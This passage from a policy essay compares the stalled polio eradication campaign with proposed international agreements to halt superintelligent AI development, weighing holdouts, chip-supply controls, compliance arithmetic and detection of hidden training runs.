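Events have not yet matched Barrett and Hoel's analysis. Nearly 20 years later, the campaign costs roughly $1 billion a year and polio still paralyses hundreds of children annually. The world is paying for eradication and getting a strict form of control, the outcome that Barrett and Hoel consider never optimal. That is a good reason to leave the present position, but it doesn't show whether to finish eradication or move to cheaper control. If the campaign is likely to finish soon, it should press on. If it is likely to remain just short of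 its goal for another 20 years, Arita and colleagues had the better argument, although the cheap form of control could paralyse far more children than polio does now.

Control might also be harder to finance than eradication. Barrett points out that a rich country that has eliminated a disease gains no direct benefit from controlling it elsewhere, so its contribution would essentially be aid. Eradication might at least let it stop vaccinating its own population.

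In August 2025, WHO's polio director, Jamal Ahmed, told the Associated Press that he expected transmission to end within 12 to 18 months, PBS reported. Sixteen months later, the virus is still spreading in Pakistan and Afghanistan. In July, Nature's *Polio should have been eradicated by now. What’s plan B?* (2026) reported that researchers were again asking whether the campaign could ever succeed.

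### Unwilling and unable

Barrett's model treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses its own vaccination rate. Pakistan's government cannot simply choose one. It wants to eliminate polio and accepts outside help, but it fails in districts where its teams cannot enter safely, do poor work, or cannot persuade parents. The weakest link is therefore smaller than a country. Under 3% of the children Pakistan tries to reach are in areas where insecurity limits vaccination. If every other child were immune, national immunity would exceed 97%, but the virus could still spread among the children in those areas. Barrett recognised in 2004 that the weakest link could be only part of a country, when he suggested that the place least favourable to eradication might be the Nigerian state of Kano.

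India failed to eliminate smallpox on its own for a similar reason: it lacked the technical and managerial expertise. It stood to gain about as much from eradication as the United States did, some $150 million a year, for an extra cost of only about $17 million. International agreement alone did little to help. Miller, Barrett and Henderson recount in *Control and Eradication* that the World Health Assembly voted unanimously in 1959 to eradicate smallpox but provided little money or support. Some 30 countries stopped transmission over the next seven years, but the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa did not. The intensified campaign that WHO began in 1967 succeeded.

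Holdouts, the states or groups that do not comply, may be unwilling or unable to do so, and the two problems need different remedies. Payment, reassurance or pressure may change an unwilling government's mind, but an unable one needs trained staff, better management and safe access. Outsiders can supply money and expertise, as they did for smallpox, but they cannot easily give a government control of territory that militants hold. This may be why decades of assistance have not been enough in Pakistan. People who are pressured to do what they cannot do may also falsify records, as some vaccinators in Nigeria did.

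Southern Afghanistan is closer to the unwilling case, though not quite the one in Barrett's model. The Taliban's objection to house-to-house visits seems political rather than financial. Outside money could in principle still change their decision, but funding has not depended on results, so they have little reason to reconsider. The militants who banned vaccination in Waziristan used the ban to bargain over drone strikes. Such holdouts may gain leverage as eradication gets closer, because everyone else has by then invested more in a campaign that each holdout can block.

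Nigeria faced both problems. Kano's leaders were unwilling to vaccinate, while Borno's government was willing but could not reach many villages.

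## How far the comparison with AI agreements holds

Almost no published work seems to compare polio eradication with AI agreements. The closest is a short passage on disease control in general in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues. The paper treats parts of AI safety as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone, much as a disease that arises in one country can spread to others. It concludes that every jurisdiction where people develop or use AI needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring. The passage does not mention polio or address what happens if a few places never acquire those capabilities.

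Researchers usually compare AI with nuclear weapons rather than with polio eradication. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about global catastrophic risks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a way to pause the training of the largest AI models and examines four precedents. Three are arrangements for controlling nuclear technology, chemical weapons and sensitive exports. The fourth is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid vaccines, but the paper uses it to show how fast a government can act, which has little to do with reaching every unvaccinated child.

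Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ a lot, because we can learn from it why a policy would fail in a new setting. The comparison with polio can be useful to AI policy in the same way.

### The argument from polio

The polio record suggests an argument against an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI, or a halt agreement for short:

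1. A single holdout can defeat the goal.
2. The last holdouts are the hardest to bring in, because the willing and able joined first.
3. No international body can force them to comply.
4. The effort therefore stalls with most of the work done and the goal unmet.

Supporters of a halt accept the first step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted the most detailed halt agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft warns that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI using present methods.

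Simple arithmetic shows why universal compliance is so demanding. Suppose each actor complies with 99% probability, independently of the others.

| Number of actors | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 190 | 15% |

The last row roughly represents a worldwide treaty, since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members. For a 90% chance that all 190 comply, each would have to be 99.94% reliable. A halt might also have to last for decades. If the 99% chance of complying applies to each year separately, ten actors have only a 13% chance of all complying for 20 years.

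These figures are probably too pessimistic. Governments watch one another, so they tend to comply together or break the rules together, which makes both full compliance and mass defection more likely than the table suggests. Most of the 190 states could not build superintelligent AI even if they tried, and a state that breaks the agreement may still fail. If each holdout had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding before others stopped it, the chance that none of the 190 succeeded would rise from 15% to 83%. A coalition could therefore greatly improve the odds without making anyone more willing to comply, by reducing the number of actors able to build superintelligence or their chances of finishing.

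### Denying outsiders the means

MIRI's proposal works largely in this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic calculations), about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. The coalition would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and restrict research into better training methods.

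They write that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. But a halt can cover every country even if some don't agree to it.

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team answered the objection that non-members would simply carry on. It pointed out that few companies can make advanced AI chips. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the finest circuits, and three companies dominate the supply of the necessary memory. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it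 would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art chips, and the chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and money towards their costs. Non-members would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and members could refuse to import their AI services. The agreement would also bar members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere, so that researchers could not continue it by moving abroad. If a state or group still seemed to be heading for superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A member that left would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters, and would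 face the same measures if it then pursued superintelligence.

MIRI admits that "without global coverage, a pause cannot fully eliminate the risk". Non-members would be costly to monitor, especially in the early years, when few members would share the expense. Members might secretly move research to non-members. If a non-member seemed close to success, members that doubted anyone could stop it might abandon the agreement and join the race. MIRI claims that partial membership can deter and disrupt dangerous projects while the coalition grows.

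### Resilience and partial coordination

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that people will suddenly lose control of it. They think nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, is very hard to enforce. It also concentrates the technology in a few organisations, so one failure could do more damage. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks. A resilient society can tolerate some holdouts, much as a well-vaccinated country can usually contain an imported case of polio.

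Resilience and nonproliferation can support each other, but they assume different worst cases. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, prevention would have to work every time, because nobody would be left to recover. A worldwide halt looks like a drastic way to prevent AI accidents if they will be serious but survivable. The comparison with polio cannot show which assumption is right, because one missed case of polio has never threatened everyone.

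In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) takes a position between the two. He supports continued investment in prevention but thinks that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. He proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would record in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans. He argues that where no institution can verify and enforce commitments, such a scheme should be judged by whether it improves coordination, since it cannot offer guarantees. Ten companies would be better prepared if they knew one another's plans, whatever an eleventh did.

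Mengesha also describes a difficulty for any agreement based on a danger threshold. In climate experiments where players must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster, contributions collapse when nobody knows how much is enough, even among players who want to cooperate. Polio campaigners can roughly estimate the share of people who must be immune, but AI developers do not know how large a training run would have to be to produce something dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their limit low for this reason, which also means that joining the agreement requires giving up more.

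### What 99% compliance would achieve

With polio, getting 99% of the way to eradication brings most of the health benefit, and children who are already protected will stay protected even if Pakistan and Afghanistan never eliminate the virus. But the campaign has to keep spending to maintain the progress it has made.

A halt agreement that covered 99% of developers might achieve far less, if a single superintelligence is enough for catastrophe. But the halt is meant to gain time for safety research, so an agreement that delayed the remaining developers by ten years would have achieved part of its purpose even if one of them eventually built a superintelligence. How much it achieved would depend on which developers were missing, since a hundred small companies could matter less than one leading laboratory.

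Ordinary safety rules do not need universal compliance. Governments can require companies to test models before release, protect those models from theft and report accidents. Each additional company that complies removes some risk, and rules that covered the companies serving 90% of users would protect most people from most everyday harms. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish between safety work that depends on the weakest participant, work that adds up across participants, and work that needs only one breakthrough that everybody can then use. They also warn that developers may move to places with looser rules, so partial coverage can shrink.

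*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that a robust and lasting global regime is possible, and recommends that the United States concentrate on domestic rules. That advice is reasonable for rules whose benefits grow with coverage, but it does not help much with a danger that one foreign developer could create alone. The polio comparison is therefore relevant to halt agreements and much less so to AI regulation in general.

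### Who the holdouts would be

A government gains nothing from polio itself, though it may save money or avoid political trouble by leaving some children unvaccinated, and militants have used vaccination bans as leverage. By contrast, a state that built superintelligent AI might expect enormous wealth and military power.

Some campaigners deny that holdouts would gain anything. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government that understood the danger would want to join a treaty and help enforce it, because building superintelligence would be suicide. If every government believed this, there would be no prisoner's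 dilemma, because each would refrain from building it whatever the others did.

The argument depends on what leaders believe, as the website concedes. A leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to gamble. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a plausible future in which either the United States or China is fairly confident of the danger, the other merely has serious doubts, and some powerful actors are openly hostile to a halt. It concludes that deterrence would fail against actors captivated by the potential rewards, so a coalition would have to make building superintelligence impossible. Companies have a further reason to gamble, since they would keep the profits if they succeeded and could not be held liable if everyone died.

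The smallpox campaign shows that rival powers can cooperate, though under easier conditions. According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from a Washington think tank, the Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and supplied 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, while the United States led the intensified effort from 1967. Both had already eliminated the disease at home and wanted to stop imported cases, and neither had to give up anything it valued. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would each have to stop developing a technology they hope to gain from, and trust that the other had stopped too.

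The holdouts also differ in strength. Wild polio survives largely where governments are weak or isolated, and many of the holdouts cannot comply. An AI agreement would depend most on the compliance of the strongest states. A government that cannot protect vaccinators is unlikely to build a leading AI laboratory, although a foreign company might try to put one on its territory.

A halt agreement partly reverses the second step of the argument from polio, because the hardest participants to bring in might be the United States and China, and the agreement cannot start without them. If both joined, they could put great pressure on everyone else. A halt agreement therefore seems more likely to fail at the beginning than to stall just short of the end. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, failed this way when the Soviet Union rejected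 it. One study in Hatz's review attributes the rejection to Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

Outsiders also have more power over AI holdouts than over polio holdouts. To eradicate polio, vaccinators must reach children in every district, and a foreign government cannot make that happen by withholding supplies. An AI halt only requires people not to do something, and they could not do it without enough chips. This is the strongest reason to think that a halt could hold even if some refuse to join.

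But denying the means has not worked perfectly for nuclear weapons either. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after having been a member. These four countries are only about 2% of the world's states, and many experts regard the treaty as a success, but a halt agreement with the same record could fail completely. China is also trying to build its own chip supply chain. MIRI considers China's progress slow, but if China succeeded, the coalition could no longer control the chip supply without it.

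### Detection and a growing task

Large AI projects should be easier to find than polio, which spreads mostly through people with no symptoms. These projects need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. To detect them, Scher and colleagues propose combining chip tracking with power monitoring, inspections and reports from whistleblowers. But research into better algorithms leaves far less physical evidence, and governments can hide a project or spread it across many small sites.

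The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, unmonitored. A 16-chip cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025. At its full theoretical speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, it would take two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, and longer in practice. A small hidden cluster is therefore currently a poor way to break the agreement.

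That margin may not last, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. This suggests that someone with a fixed stock of chips could get more and more work out of them, possibly including AI research, though it does not show that a holdout could train a dangerous model more cheaply.

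Training may also be getting more efficient very quickly. MIRI's governance team suggested in a December 2025 post that the computing needed to match an earlier model's abilities might be falling as much as 60-fold a year. If so, a training run that would take the small cluster two years today would take about 12 days if it started a year from now. The true rate is uncertain, but even a much lower one would soon make a fixed limit obsolete. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend that experts revise the limits regularly, using tests of what models can do. MIRI's agreement would let its technical body lower them at once for 30 days unless the governing council objected. But each reduction would bring more computers under supervision and make evasion easier.

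A halt would probably slow this trend, since it would also restrict the research that drives it. MIRI thinks a holdout with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. But Scher and colleagues accept that technical advances could weaken the agreement, and those advances continue while governments negotiate. Each year's newborns and vaccine-derived strains have also made new work for the polio campaign, but the share of people who must be immune has stayed much the same since 1988. If a halt agreement took as long to negotiate as the polio campaign has lasted, it might have to control ordinary computers.
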